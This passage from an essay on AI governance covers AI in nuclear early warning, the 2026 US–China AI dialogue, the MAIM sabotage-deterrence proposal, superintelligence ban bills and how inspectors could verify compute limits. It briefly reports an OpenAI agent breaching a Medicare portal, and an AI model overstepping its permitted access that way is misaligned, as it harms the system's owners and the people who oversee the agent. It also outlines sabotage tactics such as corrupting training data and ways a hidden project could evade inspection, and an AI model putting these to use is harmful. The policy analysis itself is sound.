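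AI could also remove the independent evidence that let Petrov doubt his alarm. Suppose satellites and radar each give a false warning on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they will both give one on the same day about once every 2,700 years. But if one AI system interprets both, and a flaw in it causes all the false warnings, the leader could see two matching false reports about every three years.

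The American, British and French wording of 2022 was broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it also covered actions "critical to informing" a decision, but it left open which actions are critical. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) says it matters how nuclear states define the process leading up to a decision, and suggests they identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want states to agree on how much human control is necessary and set red lines for the kinds of AI they allow in nuclear systems. One red line might bar a single AI system from interpreting both satellite and radar data.

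In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Well over 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. So the states that would have to change their systems were much more willing to promise human control of the final decision than to discuss the whole command system at the UN.

### The talks of 2026

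During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the two governments were not specifically discussing AI that far surpasses people.

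If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. An incident channel could prevent that, but Washington could warn Beijing only if the company told Washington first. After OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal, three months passed before anyone told the Australian government.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two presidents still disagreed in November.

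They met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent then gave two versions of what they had agreed about military AI, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read strictly, the first would rule out a Phalanx gun that fires by itself, while the second would allow it, along with any drone strike too small to count as major. A commander who approves 500 targets in a minute might count as "involved" in either version. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

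Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed out before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue and channel came with no verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals took to become more transparent and avoid accidental escalation, and does not regard them as arms control. Such steps can be worthwhile because they commit rivals to so little. For the same reason, they would not reassure a general who suspected that the other side had already stopped requiring human approval.

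### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of restraint that does not require trust. If one state is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether that state keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

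In one proposed series of increasingly serious measures, a state would begin by spying on an AI developer. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, bomb the data centre, or threaten assets unrelated to AI. On this account, moving the data centre underground would probably not protect the developer, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

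To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what they would attack and how, to build data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that the threat would be believed. For it to be credible, each side must think that superintelligence is close, that its rival thinks so too, and that the rival would risk war to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than the approach of superintelligence. A government might prefer to pretend nothing was happening.

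Sabotage may also delay a project rather than stop it. Suppose building a superintelligence would take two years, and each attack destroys four months' progress. If the saboteurs succeed every six months, the project gains only two months each half-year and takes about six years. If they succeed once a year, it takes about three. In thezvi's view, sabotage by people will probably become less effective as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

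The proposal is also weak on infrastructure because it aims to stop one state from dominating the others, and a state can hand its own power grid to AI without threatening anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues even consider careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential. Once a data centre runs hospitals and a power grid, disabling it could kill many civilians, even if it is in a desert. Its owner would probably treat sabotage as an act of war, so rivals would hesitate to attempt it. Some governments might see that hesitation as a reason to hand over infrastructure sooner.

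### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December.

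Reason objects that lawmakers would have to ban something short of superintelligence, since a ban that takes effect only once superintelligence exists would come too late. But a broad list of precursors would ban useful systems that people already have, and a narrow one would let developers get very close to superintelligence. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

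The bill's critics can also appeal to competitive pressure, since a national ban would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, and a country that halted alone could lose its lead. If the race is a trust dilemma, a halt becomes attractive once each side trusts the other enough. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the two sides would ever reach that level of trust. They argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. But their own proposal also depends on inspections. They mainly disagree with supporters of a moratorium about whether a treaty could make states cooperate without a threat of force.

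### What inspectors would have to see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often fail to limit weapons even when limits would save both of them money. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own country win a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other. Coe and Vaynman find that this problem undermined agreements during the Cold War and over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War.

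Limits on how AI is used inside infrastructure are particularly hard to verify. Foreign inspectors would have to study the control software and learn which breakers could black out a city to confirm that dispatchers approve switching orders. They would have to examine the nuclear command system to confirm that a president receives warnings that AI has not filtered. No government is likely to allow either inspection. Even if one did, it could change the AI's permissions an hour after the inspectors left.

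Building a superintelligence has so far seemed to require many thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and months of work. Inspectors can count chips and measure power use without learning how to attack a grid. If they visit once a month, and each visit has an independent 30% chance of detecting a forbidden project, they have a 99% chance of catching one that lasts a year. With the same schedule and detection rate, they would have only about a 7% chance of catching a government that drops human approval for a single week during a crisis.

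A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 shows what a halt might involve. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a cheater with 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach the limit, but one with 100 would need less than ten months, so inspectors would have to find fairly small collections of chips.

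Better algorithms would make limits on computing harder to enforce. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a cheater could do the same work with one twenty-seventh of the operations. The draft treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well, but inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips. Ordinary AI services also use the same chips as forbidden projects, so inspectors would need to know something about what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI verifier could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was following the rules. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the verifier.

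A halt to development therefore looks easier to verify than a limit on use, though no government has yet shown that it can verify a halt at this scale. That advantage would disappear once somebody had built a superintelligence, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and a government might be able to store a copy on a few disks. The limits left to negotiate would then mostly be limits on use.
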